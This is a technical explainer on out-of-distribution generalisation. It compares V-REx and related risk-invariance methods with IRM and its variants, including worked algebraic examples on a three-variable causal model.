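# Equal risks or one invariant function: how V-REx-type and IRM-type methods for out-of-distribution generalisation differ

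## Prediction across several domains, and its link to causes

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the task of predicting well on data that differ systematically from the training data. For example, a hospital may use a diagnostic model trained on other hospitals' patients, or a wildlife survey may run an image classifier on cameras in a new forest. One line of research uses training data from several settings and treats the differences between them as evidence of what may change in a new one. Risk-invariance methods, such as V-REx, use this evidence to look for a predictor whose average error is the same in every setting. Function-invariance methods, such as invariant risk minimisation (IRM), use it to look for features of the input from which the expected outcome is the same function in every setting. Both families of methods relax an older statistical procedure for finding causes.

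### Domains, risk and the worst case

The usual illustration is a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. Most photographed cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts, so a neural network can do well in training by recognising the landscape. It then fails on a cow on a beach. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019), the paper that introduced IRM, supposes that the photographs come from two countries, and that the cows stand on green in 80% of the pictures from one and 90% from the other. Pooling the photographs shows only a strong link between cows and green, but comparing the two countries shows that the link varies, which is a reason to distrust it.

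Each country is a *domain*: a setting with its own joint distribution of inputs X and outcome Y. (Many papers say "environment".) The *risk* of a predictor f in domain e is its expected loss there,

R_e(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where the expectation runs over the data of domain e and the loss ℓ is often the squared error. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which is ordinary training, pools the data of all domains and picks the predictor with the lowest average loss on the pool. It will use the background, because on the pool the background helps.

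Many researchers instead aim to minimise the *worst-case risk*, the largest value of R_e(f) over all domains that could occur, including those absent from the training data. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), who introduced the risk-invariance method EQRM in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, stress that this problem cannot be solved without restricting how domains may differ. Minimising the largest risk among the training domains does not remove the difficulty. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, under standard regularity conditions, the result is a stationary point of a weighted average of the training risks. This is close to ERM with the domains reweighted, and green remains a good sign of a cow however the 80% and 90% domains are weighted.

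The worst case is also a pessimistic target. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, rework the example so that the background matches the animal in 95% of pictures in one domain and 70% in the other. A predictor that ignores the background is the right choice for a new domain where the match falls to zero, but it may lose accuracy wherever the match stays above one half.

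One common restriction on how domains differ is *covariate shift*, in which the distribution of the inputs changes but the relation of Y to them does not. If the new country merely had more cows photographed from behind, that would be covariate shift. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), who introduced V-REx in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, observe that pure covariate shift leaves no misleading feature to remove, since the full input has the same relation to Y everywhere. In the cow problem, the probability of "cow" given the same picture changes between domains, so we need some account of which relations change and which hold.

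### Causes, effects and interventions

Causal models can describe how domains differ. A *structural equation model* (SEM) has one equation per variable, which gives that variable as a function of its direct causes (its "parents") and a noise term. The noise terms are independent of one another, and no variable causes itself, even indirectly. An *intervention* replaces one or more of the equations, for instance by holding a variable constant or making its noise larger. Each intervention produces a new joint distribution, and so a new domain.

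Arjovsky and colleagues work with a model of three variables:

- X₁ = noise with variance σ²
- Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
- X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

X₁ is a cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect of Y. The two training domains have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. The least-squares coefficients for predicting Y are then as follows.

| Inputs in the regression | Coefficients when σ² = 10 | Coefficients when σ² = 20 |
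|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ only | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on X₁ keeps the same coefficient across domains. It is the *causal predictor*, which gives the expected value of Y from its direct causes alone. A predictor that infers Y from its effects, here from X₂, is *anti-causal*. The anti-causal predictor is far more accurate in the training domains. The best regression on X₂ has a mean squared error just under 1 in both, while the causal predictor has errors of 10 and 20. ERM therefore puts most of its weight on X₂. If an intervention sets X₂ to one million, the anti-causal prediction rises to nearly a million, whatever Y is, while the causal prediction does not change. Since X₂ can take any value in some possible domain, only the causal predictor has a finite worst-case risk, provided the noise in Y itself stays within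 a finite range.

The equation for Y contains its parents (its direct causes) and a noise term. An intervention on any other variable may change the values the parents take, or how the effects respond to Y, but it does not change that equation. For given values of the parents, Y therefore has the same distribution in every domain. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, prove this for linear SEMs and extend it to nonlinear ones. The result needs the full set of direct causes. If one is missing, its influence enters the residual (the gap between the actual and predicted outcome), which can then shift when the missing cause does. A remote cause cannot reliably replace a direct one, because an intervention on a variable between it and Y can cut the connection. The result also requires that nobody intervenes on Y, because the argument depends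 on the mechanism that produces the outcome staying the same.

In many applications the inputs are mostly effects. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, discuss a model that screened for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina's blood vessels, at 11 clinics in Thailand. The photograph is an effect of the disease, and also of the lighting in the room, the state of the camera and the use of eye drops, so none of the pixels is a parent of Y. Part of the image can still be stable, meaning that its distribution given the disease stays fixed while the link between disease and lighting varies from clinic to clinic. Wang and Veitch contrast this with a diagnosis from many medical tests. The tests reflect both causes and effects of a disease, and their relation to patients' demographics differs between hospitals. In that structure,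 unlike in the retinopathy example, the stable part of the input is exactly the set of causal parents.

### Invariant causal prediction

If direct causes imply a stable relation, one can try to infer the causes by looking for stable relations. Peters and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure called *invariant causal prediction*.

1. For every subset of the input variables, regress Y on that subset. Test whether the same coefficients hold in all domains and leave residuals that have the same distribution everywhere and are independent of the inputs in the subset.
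2. Keep every subset that the test does not reject.
3. Report the variables that all the kept subsets have in common.

The third step is needed because the set of parents is rarely the only subset to pass. In *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, Patel (2026) shows exactly which subsets pass when the domains vary enough to expose both a missing parent and an included effect. These are the subsets that contain all the parents of Y and none of its descendants, and the smallest is the set of parents itself. With less variation, more subsets pass and the intersection shrinks. With a single domain, the empty subset passes automatically, so the procedure returns no variables.

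The reward for this caution is an error guarantee. Suppose the test wrongly rejects an invariant subset at most 5% of the time. Then the true set of causes is among the kept subsets at least 95% of the time, and whenever it is, the intersection cannot contain a variable outside it. The user needs no prior knowledge of the causal graph, nor of which variables the interventions hit. (Peters and colleagues also prove, for certain interventions, that the procedure recovers every parent.)

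Peters and colleagues tested the method on the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, measured in 160 unmodified samples and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. They treated the unmodified samples as one domain and the deletion strains as the other, holding back the deletions they needed to check a given prediction. The method predicted eight cause-and-effect pairs that they could check against the held-back data, and six were right. Random guessing would be right 9.2% of the time, and none of the rival methods got more than two of its top eight right. Eight predictions is a small sample, though, and the results depended on the settings. With a looser requirement on how well the model must fit, 9 of 21 predictions were right.

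### Why the procedure is demanding

The condition on the residuals applies to their whole distribution, so it also constrains the noise in Y. In the three-variable model above, the residuals of the causal predictor have variance 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. Given enough data, a test will reject X₁, the true cause. It will also reject the empty subset, because the variance of Y changes, and the two subsets with X₂, because their coefficients are unstable. The procedure therefore identifies no cause. This failure is safe because it produces no false claim, but the procedure still misses a cause whose coefficient is constant across domains. Arjovsky and colleagues give this as a reason to look for a different condition, because noise levels vary in real problems and do not affect the best prediction rule.

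The guarantee also depends on how reliable the test is. Patel tried tests for relations of arbitrary shape, and two natural designs rejected truly invariant subsets 49.3% and 100% of the time, compared with a nominal rate of 5%. The design Patel finally chose still rejected them too often.

An exhaustive search must consider 2^p subsets of p variables, so it slows down quickly as p grows. Peters and colleagues could search all 8,192 subsets when they analysed the school records of 4,739 American pupils, split into two domains by distance from the nearest four-year college. They could not do this for the yeast genes, so they first cut the candidates for each gene to ten and then considered subsets of at most three. This left 176 subsets per gene, but lost any true cause that the first cut missed. The simulations in *sHAIL-Causal* (2026), a paper on a sequential version of the procedure, used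 four to nine variables, and the time for the exhaustive search roughly doubled with each added variable. A greedy search, which never reconsiders a rejected move, slowed down much less but became more prone to error as variables were added.

Better algorithms are unlikely to remove this obstacle in general. Gu and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any non-trivial invariant linear predictor exists, even with two domains and when all the covariances are known exactly. No known algorithm solves an NP-hard problem quickly on every instance, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Their version of the problem requires only equal coefficients and ignores the distribution of the residuals, so dropping the requirement on the residuals does not by itself make the search over subsets easy.

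The procedure can hardly be applied to images, because a subset of pixels is not a plausible list of causes and the relevant variables, such as the shape of the animal, are not given in advance. Both later families therefore replace the search over subsets with gradient descent, adding a term to the training objective that encourages some form of invariance. This lets them be used with neural networks, but they lose the error guarantee.

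### Two ways to relax the condition

Peters and colleagues had already weakened the condition in their calculations. Their working hypothesis is that the regression coefficients and the residual variance are equal in all domains, and they don't compare the rest of the distribution. This can lose information. In one of their examples, Y is the sum of a single cause X and noise, and the second domain multiplies X by a random factor whose mean square is one. Y then has the same mean and variance in both domains, so the empty subset passes the weaker test and the method doesn't detect X as a cause. Comparing the full distributions would detect the change in the shape of Y's distribution.

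Each family of methods keeps one half of this working hypothesis. Risk-invariance methods keep the condition on the size of the errors, so one predictor must have the same average squared residual, and hence the same risk, in every domain. Krueger and colleagues say that their principle requires equal risks, not equal residuals. Function-invariance methods keep a more general form of the condition on the coefficients. The conditional mean of Y given the chosen features must be the same function in every domain, but the spread of Y around that mean can vary. Patel confirms that this is strictly weaker than requiring the whole conditional distribution to match.

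Wang and Veitch group IRM and V-REx together, as methods that look for a representation on which one fixed predictor minimises risk in all domains. The three-variable model shows why the difference between them matters. Its causal predictor is the same function in both domains, so it satisfies the invariant-function condition, but its risks of 10 and 20 violate the equal-risk condition. A risk-invariance method can settle on the causal predictor only if Y is equally hard to predict from its causes in every domain, a condition called domain homoskedasticity. Equal risk constrains only one number per domain, so a predictor can achieve it without being the best available in any of them.

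The aims differ too. Krueger and colleagues want good predictions in new domains, for which a non-causal relation is sometimes enough, whereas Peters and colleagues wanted to find the causes. Comparing the families therefore requires examining what each relaxation gives up, and whether what remains is enough to identify the causes of Y or to keep the error low in an unseen domain.

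## How methods equalise risks, and how methods keep one function optimal

Gradient descent requires each condition to be expressed as a number that shrinks as the condition comes closer to holding. The equal-risk condition converts almost directly, because the spread of the risks is already such a number. Converting the requirement that one function be optimal everywhere takes several steps and some approximation.

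### V-REx: a penalty on the variance of the risks

With m training domains, Krueger and colleagues minimise

R_1(f) + … + R_m(f) + β · Var(R_1(f), …, R_m(f)).

The parameter β ≥ 0 controls how strongly the objective penalises differences in risk across domains. At β = 0, only the sum of the risks remains, which is ERM with equal weight on each domain. As β grows without limit, the objective goes to infinity for every predictor whose risks differ across domains.

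In an invented example, predictor A has a risk of 1 in the first domain and 3 in the second, and predictor B has a risk of 3.2 in both. A is better in each domain, so ERM would pick it. The variance of A's risks is 1, so the V-REx objective is 4 + β for A and 6.4 for B, and V-REx picks B once β exceeds 2.4.

The penalty equalises risks by changing the weight on domain e in the gradient from 1 to 1 + (2β/m)(R_e − average risk). For A, this gives a weight of 1 − β on the easier domain and 1 + β on the harder one. At β = 1, the easier domain drops out of the update. Above 1, its weight is negative and gradient descent raises its risk. Krueger and colleagues concede that this is counter-intuitive, but a low risk can be a symptom of relying on a spurious feature. A classifier that relies on green backgrounds has a lower risk in domains where green is a better sign of a cow, and it can lose that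 advantage only by ignoring the background.

### MM-REx: weights below zero

Krueger and colleagues derive the idea from worst-case training. Their minimax version, MM-REx, minimises the largest value of

a_1 R_1(f) + … + a_m R_m(f)

over all weights that sum to one, with no weight below a floor a_min. If the floor is zero, the weights describe a mixture of the training domains, and the largest value is simply the highest training risk. If the floor is negative, the maximum puts a_min on every domain except the hardest and all the remaining weight on the hardest. The objective then has a closed form:

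(1 − m·a_min) · (highest risk) + a_min · (sum of risks).

A negative weight corresponds to extrapolation. The risk of a fixed predictor is linear in the data distribution, so its risk on a mixture of two domains is the weighted average of its two risks, and the same formula applies outside the range of mixtures. In the cow example, if the two countries differ only in the share of cows on green (80% and 90%), weights of 2 and −1 describe a country where the share is 70%, and weights of 8 and −7 describe one where it is 10%. Weights of 11 and −10 would give an impossible share of −20%, so MM-REx can guard against domains that cannot exist as well as ones that can.

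With a floor of −1, predictor A scores 2 × 3 − 1 = 5, and B still scores 3.2. B has the lower, and therefore better, score for any floor below −0.1, whereas ordinary worst-case training, which has a floor of zero, would choose A.

For two domains, the MM-REx objective equals the average risk plus (½ − a_min) times the absolute gap between the risks. V-REx penalises the square of the gap instead. The squared penalty has a smoother gradient when the risks are nearly equal, and Krueger and colleagues found V-REx simpler, more stable and more effective than MM-REx.

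### EQRM: lowering a high quantile of the risks

Eastwood and colleagues instead assume that the training domains and any future domain are independent draws from one distribution over domains. A predictor's risks across domains then also form a distribution, and with probability α its risk in a new domain is at most the α-quantile of that distribution. EQRM minimises this quantile.

1. Compute the average loss in each training domain.
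2. Fit a smooth distribution to these m numbers. By default, EQRM places a bell curve on each, with a width proportional to their standard deviation.
3. Find the α-quantile of the fitted distribution.
4. Adjust the network's parameters in the direction that lowers this quantile.

The smoothing in the second step is essential because, without it, the distribution would end at the highest training risk, and minimising a high quantile would be equivalent to ordinary worst-case training. The smoothed distribution has a tail beyond the highest observed risk, and this tail is longer when the risks are further apart.

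This is easiest to see if a single normal distribution replaces the bell curves. The quantile is then

average risk + z_α · (standard deviation of the risks),

where z_α is the α-quantile of the standard normal distribution: 0 at α = 0.5, about 1.28 at 0.9 and 2.33 at 0.99. For predictor A the average is 2 and the standard deviation (with the usual sample correction) is 1.41, so its 0.9-quantile is 3.8. B has no spread and stays at 3.2. B becomes the better choice at an α of about 0.8.

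As α approaches 1, z_α grows without limit and the selected predictor's standard deviation falls to zero, provided that some predictor with equal, finite risks exists. If B is available, the selected predictor's quantile cannot exceed 3.2. Since squared errors are never negative, its standard deviation can be at most 3.2/z_α. That bound shrinks slowly and is still 1.4 at α = 0.99. In experiments on coloured digits, Eastwood and colleagues used values of α up to 1 − e^(−1000), for which z_α is about 45. Nobody can estimate a probability that extreme from two domains, so α serves as a penalty weight in these experiments.

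Eastwood and colleagues accept that α has a less precise meaning when there are few domains. They prove that the estimated quantile approaches the true one as the number of domains and the amount of data in each increase. To give α its literal meaning, they suggest sampling domains at random, for example by collecting data from 100 randomly chosen US hospitals and then deploying the system in all US hospitals. In practice, domains are rarely sampled this way.

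The Gaussian version of EQRM penalises the standard deviation of the risks, where V-REx penalises their variance. The gradient of the variance with respect to the risks shrinks as the risks converge, but that of the standard deviation does not. A fixed α in EQRM therefore acts like a V-REx penalty weight β that rises during training. With two domains, the standard deviation is proportional to the absolute difference between the two risks, so this version of EQRM and MM-REx are the same objective with different settings.

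### IRM: one top layer that is optimal in every domain

Arjovsky and colleagues split the predictor into two parts. A representation Φ turns the input into features, and a top layer w turns the features into a prediction. IRM is then a constrained problem:

- minimise the sum of the risks R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,
- subject to the condition that, in every training domain, no other top layer on the same features has a lower risk than w.

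The constraint does not limit the risk itself, so the noise in Y can differ between domains. Minimising the sum of the risks selects the most accurate predictor among those that meet the constraint. Without this objective, a representation that maps every input to the same value could be chosen, since it meets the constraint whenever the average of Y is the same in all domains.

Under squared error, the best prediction from features with value h is the conditional mean E[Y | Φ(X) = h]. The same holds for a 0/1 outcome under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, because the mean of a 0/1 variable is the probability of a 1. If the top layer w may be any function of the features, one w can therefore be optimal in two domains exactly when their conditional means agree at every feature value that occurs in both.

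This is a two-level problem, because each constraint contains a minimisation. Every change to Φ changes the best top layer in each domain, so an exact method would have to recompute them all at every step.

### The steps from IRM to IRMv1

Arjovsky and colleagues first replace the constraints with a penalty for the distance between w and the best top layer in each domain. If w is linear and the loss is squared error, the best top layer has a formula, which comes from the normal equations of least squares:

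w_e = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ E[ΦY].

The most obvious penalty, the squared distance between w and w_e, is hard to minimise by gradient descent. In the earlier three-variable model, X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect. If the features are X₁ and c·X₂, and w gives the first a weight of one and the second a weight of zero, the invariant solution is c = 0. But when c is tiny and non-zero, least squares compensates with a very large coefficient on c·X₂, so the penalty is very large just beside the solution. The penalty then falls as c grows, so gradient descent moves away from the solution.

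The remedy is to avoid the matrix inverse and measure how badly w violates the normal equations:

‖E[ΦΦᵀ]w − E[ΦY]‖².

In the same example this equals c²σ⁴, which is 100c² in the domain with σ² = 10 and 400c² in the domain with σ² = 20. Both are smooth and reach their minimum at c = 0.

Dividing the features by 1,000 and multiplying w by 1,000 still shrinks the penalty without changing any prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues prevent this by fixing w. In principle, fixing w rules out no predictors, since Φ can absorb any invertible change to the top layer. For linear predictors, they prove that even a single number, w = 1, is enough to express every invariant solution, in which case Φ is the whole predictor f.

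With w reduced to a single number, the violation of the normal equation is, up to a factor of two, the derivative of the risk with respect to w. A derivative exists for other losses too, which gives the general form of IRMv1:

minimise the sum over domains of R_e(f) + λ · (derivative of R_e(w·f) with respect to w, at w = 1)².

Here λ is the weight of the penalty. Under squared error the derivative is 2E[f(X)(f(X) − Y)]. It is zero when scaling all predictions in that domain by a common factor would not reduce the risk.

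This test is much weaker than the original constraint, because IRM requires a whole function to agree across domains, while IRMv1 checks only one number in each. A predictor that always outputs zero passes the test, so Arjovsky and colleagues rely on the risk term to rule it out. Later papers found other unwanted predictors that the risk term does not rule out. The penalty is also non-convex. For linear predictors under squared error, the coefficient vectors that satisfy each domain's condition form an ellipsoid that passes through zero. The solutions are the points where these ellipsoids intersect. These points may form several separate pieces, so the result can depend on where training starts.

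When the penalty is estimated from small batches of data, squaring the noisy derivative makes the estimate too large on average. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the derivatives from two independent batches of the same domain.

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) makes IRM tractable without the fixed scalar. It gives each domain its own top layer and predicts with the average of them all. The algorithm adjusts one domain's layer at a time to lower that domain's risk, until it reaches an equilibrium where no such adjustment lowers that domain's risk. Since changing one layer can turn the average into any function in the class, the average must then be optimal for every domain, which is IRM's constraint. The argument requires only that sums and multiples of allowed top layers are also allowed, so the layers need not be linear.

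### Both penalties on the same predictor

Suppose that predictor A, when multiplied by w, has these risks under squared error:

- domain 1: w² − 3w + 3
- domain 2: w² − w + 3

At w = 1 the risks are 1 and 3, as before, and their derivatives, 2w − 3 and 2w − 1, are −1 and +1. Before multiplication by β and λ respectively, the V-REx penalty is the variance of the risks, which is 1, and the IRMv1 penalty is the sum of the squared derivatives, (−1)² + 1² = 2. In domain 1 the predictions are too small, and multiplying them by 1.5 would lower the risk to 0.75. In domain 2 they are too large, and the best multiplier is 0.5.

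The table adds two variations. In the first, Y has extra independent noise with variance 2 in domain 1. In the second, the predictions have the right scale in both domains, but Y is noisier in domain 2.

| Case | Risks | Derivatives | V-REx penalty | IRMv1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor A | 1 and 3 | −1 and +1 | 1 | 2 |
| A, with extra noise in domain 1 | 3 and 3 | −1 and +1 | 0 | 2 |
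| Right scale in both, unequal noise | 1 and 3 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 |

Extra noise in domain 1 makes the two risks equal by accident, so the V-REx penalty is zero even though the predictions are still wrong in opposite directions in the two domains. When the predictions have the right scale but the noise differs between domains, the IRMv1 penalty is zero, because multiplying the predictions by any number other than 1 would raise both risks. V-REx still penalises the difference between the risks in this case.

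V-REx compares risks across domains, so its penalty is always zero when there is only one domain. The IRMv1 penalty is a sum of separate terms, each computed from one domain's data, and it never compares the derivatives. If both derivatives were −1, so that both domains needed the same correction, the penalty would still be 2.

### When only the inputs shift

Pure covariate shift leaves the relation between Y and the full input unchanged, so a representation that keeps the whole input satisfies IRM's constraint. The best top layer on this representation is E[Y | X], which ERM would also find with enough data and a flexible enough model.

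V-REx still gives a domain more weight in the gradient if it contains more of the difficult inputs, because its risk is higher. This can help a model that is too simple, or has too little data, to fit every kind of input well. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with a predictor that meets "costly" and "cheap" inputs and can only choose how often to answer "costly". Calling a costly input cheap loses 4 points, and the reverse mistake loses 2. If 10% of inputs are costly in one training domain and 20% in the other, ERM always answers "cheap", for average losses of 0.4 and 0.8, and so does minimising the higher training risk. In a new domain with 90% costly inputs, the average loss of this strategy is 3.6. Equalising the risks requires answering "costly" two-thirds of the time, which loses an average of 1.33 in every possible domain. This is the lowest achievable worst-case loss, but it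 is higher than ERM's loss in both training domains.

Extra effort on the harder domain is wasted when the difficulty comes from noise. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a poor fit from noise that no model could predict, and that it may therefore make predictions equally bad in every domain.

IRM's insensitivity to covariate shift also depends on the model being able to represent the true relation. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example Y = X², where X is normally distributed around zero with a different variance in each domain. The only invariant linear rule is the one that always predicts zero, even though X is the sole cause of Y and determines it exactly. They recommend lowering the penalty weight when the model is this limited.

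### Memorisation, and when to switch the penalty on

V-REx and IRMv1 compute their penalties on the training examples, which a large network can fit almost perfectly, including their noise. The loss is then close to zero in every domain, and so is the variance of the losses. The IRMv1 derivative also vanishes, because under squared error it contains the factor f(X) − Y, which is zero for every memorised example. Krueger and colleagues saw this on a coloured-digit task, where training with ERM alone eventually drove both penalties towards zero. A small penalty at that stage is not evidence that the network ignores colour.

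Zero training error can be harmless. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that if some predictor has no error in any domain, the best invariant predictor has none either, and ERM can be a sensible way to look for it, given data from many domains. Zero training error is a problem when the outcomes contain noise and the network memorises it.

Applying a strong penalty from the first step causes a different problem. Before the network has learned any useful features, the easiest way to reduce either penalty is to predict nearly the same thing for every input, and the network can get stuck there. Krueger and colleagues therefore suggest training with ERM first, so that the network learns features that predict the outcome, and then using the penalty to select the stable ones. In their digit experiments, the best results came from increasing the penalty weight sharply after about 100 passes through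 the data. The network was relying on colour by then, but its accuracy on uncoloured digits had kept improving, so it was also learning about shape.

They propose using only the training domains to decide when to increase the penalty. Under their rule, the penalty increases when accuracy on held-out examples begins to fall behind accuracy on the training examples, which is the usual sign that memorisation has begun. They derived the rule from the same digit runs that it explains, and they say it needs testing on another task.

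Eastwood and colleagues used a simpler schedule. On coloured digits, they ran 400 steps of ERM, then switched to the IRM, V-REx or EQRM objective for the last 200 steps. All three did much worse from a random start. Lowering the learning rate after the switch seemed to make training more stable, and EQRM often needed a lower rate than the other methods because its gradients were larger.

The timing and weight of the penalty are hard to set fairly. For the digit task, Eastwood and colleagues chose the range of settings by accuracy in the test domain, as earlier papers had done, and then used a validation set from that domain to pick the best setting. Such data would not be available for a truly new domain.

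## A three-variable model solved exactly

With neural networks, the result of V-REx or IRM depends on the architecture, training schedule and penalty weight as well as on the condition the method imposes. A linear model with one cause and one effect of the outcome avoids these complications because each method's solution can be derived exactly with algebra. The model below generalises the earlier three-variable example by letting each noise term have its own variance. Each method's solution then depends on which variances change between domains, and sometimes on their size.

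### The risk and IRM's condition

The three equations are

- X₁ = N₁
- Y = X₁ + N_Y
- X₂ = Y + N₂

The noise terms are independent with mean zero and variances s₁, s_Y and s₂, and each domain has its own values for these. The pair (b₁, b₂) denotes the linear predictor b₁X₁ + b₂X₂. The causal predictor is (1, 0), and the anti-causal predictor that copies X₂ is (0, 1).

Substituting the equations into the predictor gives its error:

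prediction − Y = (b₁ + b₂ − 1)N₁ + (b₂ − 1)N_Y + b₂N₂.

Since the noise terms are independent, the products of different terms average to zero. Under squared error the risk is therefore

R = (b₁ + b₂ − 1)²·s₁ + (b₂ − 1)²·s_Y + b₂²·s₂.

Krueger and colleagues derive this formula for the model with arbitrary coefficients, and Eastwood and colleagues use it to compare the two kinds of invariance.

X₁ and X₂ can be thought of as two noisy measurements of Y. X₁ = Y − N_Y has error variance s_Y, and X₂ = Y + N₂ has error variance s₂. When b₁ + b₂ = 1, the prediction is a weighted average of the two measurements, N₁ drops out, and the risk is b₁²·s_Y + b₂²·s₂. This expression stays the same if the two inputs are swapped along with their error variances. It therefore doesn't show that X₁ is the cause and X₂ the effect, and a method that uses only risks can distinguish them only by which one's error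 variance changes.

IRM uses more information. As explained above, the derivative in the IRMv1 penalty is 2E[f(X)(f(X) − Y)] under squared error. Here the prediction f(X) is (b₁ + b₂)N₁ + b₂N_Y + b₂N₂. Multiplying it by the error, averaging, setting the result to zero and reversing the signs gives a condition that must hold in every domain:

(b₁ + b₂)(1 − b₁ − b₂)·s₁ + b₂(1 − b₂)·s_Y − b₂²·s₂ = 0.

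This condition does distinguish the two inputs. The causal predictor (1, 0) satisfies it for any variances, because its error comes only from N_Y, which is uncorrelated with X₁. For (0, 1), the left side is −s₂. The error is N₂, which is part of X₂, so multiplying the prediction by a number slightly below one would lower the risk in every domain.

If the noise is normally distributed, the condition holds exactly when the conditional mean of Y given the prediction is the same function in every domain, so the results below apply to IRM as well as to IRMv1. Unless stated otherwise, the results are for the strict form of each method. Strict V-REx picks the predictor with the lowest risk among those whose risks are equal across domains, and strict IRM picks the one with the lowest average risk among those that meet its condition in every domain.

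### When the causes predict equally well everywhere

The causal predictor's risk in this model is s_Y. In general, this risk is the variance of Y given its causes, averaged over the domain's inputs. Risk-invariance methods can find the causes only if this average is the same in every domain, a condition called domain homoskedasticity.

The condition can fail because the noise differs between domains, for example if one hospital records the outcome less precisely than another. It can also fail because the noise depends on the input and the distribution of inputs differs between domains. If an outcome is harder to predict in older patients, a hospital with older patients has a higher causal risk, even when patients of any given age are equally predictable at every hospital.

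A small change to the model shows the effect of shifting inputs. Let the noise in Y be X₁·M, where M is independent of everything else and has mean zero and variance one. The expected value of Y given X₁ is still X₁, but the variance of Y given X₁ is now X₁². If s₁ rises from 1 to 4 between domains, the causal predictor's risk also rises from 1 to 4, although nobody has changed the equation for Y. The new noise is still uncorrelated with X₁, so both formulas above hold with s_Y = s₁. Equal risks then require

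(b₁ + b₂ − 1)² + (b₂ − 1)² = 0,

whose only solution is the anti-causal (0, 1). IRM's condition leaves only (1, 0) and the predictor that always outputs zero, and IRM picks (1, 0) because its risk is lower.

Papers use the related terms differently. Krueger and colleagues use "heteroskedasticity" for noise that varies across inputs, and "domain-heteroskedasticity" for noise that varies across domains at a given input. Their theory assumes that Y is equally hard to predict at every input. If the mechanism for Y is also fixed, this guarantees domain homoskedasticity, but the assumption is stronger than necessary, since noise can vary across inputs as long as its average is the same in each domain. They mention the alternative of assuming that the input distribution does not shift, but find this hard to justify when the domains come from interventions on the inputs.

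The original example in Arjovsky and colleagues, where s₁ and s_Y rise together from 10 to 20, gives the same equations. The strict form of V-REx picks (0, 1), with a risk of 1 in both domains, and IRM picks (1, 0). *Against All Likelihood* (2026), which gives philosophical arguments for pursuing invariance, also uses an IRM example in which each domain sets the noise scale. It takes the invariant regressor to be the mechanism from X₁ to Y. In the three-variable model, whether IRM's solution is that mechanism depends on which noise scales change.

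### Four pairs of domains

In the table, every variance that is not mentioned equals 1 in both domains.

| Case | Change between the domains | V-REx solution | Its risks | IRM solution | Its risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | s₂ goes from 1 to 4 | (1, 0) | 1 and 1 | (1, 0) | 1 and 1 |
| (b) | s_Y goes from 1 to 4 | (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | (1, 0) | 1 and 4 |
| (c) | s₁ goes from 1 to 4 | (½, ½) | ½ and ½ | (½, ½) | ½ and ½ |
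| (d) | s_Y and s₂ both go from 1 to 4 | no predictor has equal risks | – | (½, ½) | ½ and 2 |

**In case (a), the noise in the effect changes between domains.** The two risks differ by 3b₂², so equal risks require b₂ = 0, and b₁ = 1 then gives the lowest risk. For IRM, subtracting one domain's condition from the other's also gives 3b₂² = 0. The remaining condition, b₁(1 − b₁) = 0, allows only the causal predictor (b₁ = 1) and the zero predictor (b₁ = 0). IRM selects the causal predictor because the zero predictor has a higher risk, 2.

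ERM uses both inputs, with weights of about (0.71, 0.29). Its risks in the two training domains are about 0.59 and 0.84, both lower than the causal predictor's. It does worse than the causal predictor only in a new domain where s₂ is above 6.

In practice the penalty weight β is finite, and V-REx approaches the causal predictor slowly as β grows. The variance of the risks is proportional to b₂⁴, so the penalty almost vanishes well before b₂ reaches zero. The coefficient b₂ falls from 0.29 at β = 0 to 0.22 at β = 10, 0.07 at β = 1,000 and 0.008 at β = 1,000,000. For large β, it shrinks roughly in proportion to the cube root of 1/β, so making it ten times smaller takes a β about a thousand times larger. IRMv1 follows the same pattern, because a small increase in b₁ can cancel most of its penalty.

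The Gaussian version of EQRM penalises the standard deviation, which is proportional to b₂². Its solution is b₂ = 1/(3.5 + 2.12·z_α), which is 0.12 at α = 0.99. The extreme setting from the coloured-digit experiments, where z_α is about 45, would reduce b₂ to 0.01.

**Case (b): the noise in Y changes.** For V-REx, this case mirrors case (a), because X₁ is now the measurement whose error changes between environments. The difference between the risks is 3(1 − b₂)², so equal risks require b₂ = 1, and the risk is then lowest at b₁ = 0. V-REx's weights of (0, 1) are therefore further from the causal predictor than ERM's weights of (0.29, 0.71).

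For IRM, subtracting the two conditions gives 3b₂(1 − b₂) = 0, so b₂ must be 0 or 1. With b₂ = 1 the condition becomes −b₁(1 + b₁) = 1, which has no real solution. This leaves b₂ = 0 and the causal predictor. Its average risk is 2.5, compared with 0.71 for ERM, so IRM recovers the cause but is much less accurate than ERM on the training domains.

**Case (c): the spread of the cause changes.** The difference between the risks is 3(b₁ + b₂ − 1)², so every weighted average of the two measurements has equal risks. V-REx picks the most accurate average, which gives more weight to the measurement with less error:

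b₂ = s_Y/(s_Y + s₂), with risk s_Y·s₂/(s_Y + s₂).

When both error variances are 1, both weights are ½ and the risk is ½. Four predictors meet IRM's condition: (0, 0), (1, 0), (½, ½) and (−½, ½). The causal predictor, (1, 0), is one of them, but (½, ½) has half its risk, so IRM selects (½, ½).

Neither method identifies the cause, because this is pure covariate shift. Given X₁ and X₂, the distribution of Y depends only on s_Y and s₂, which have not changed, so ERM finds the same predictor in every domain. Adding domains would not help if s₁ were still the only variance that changed.

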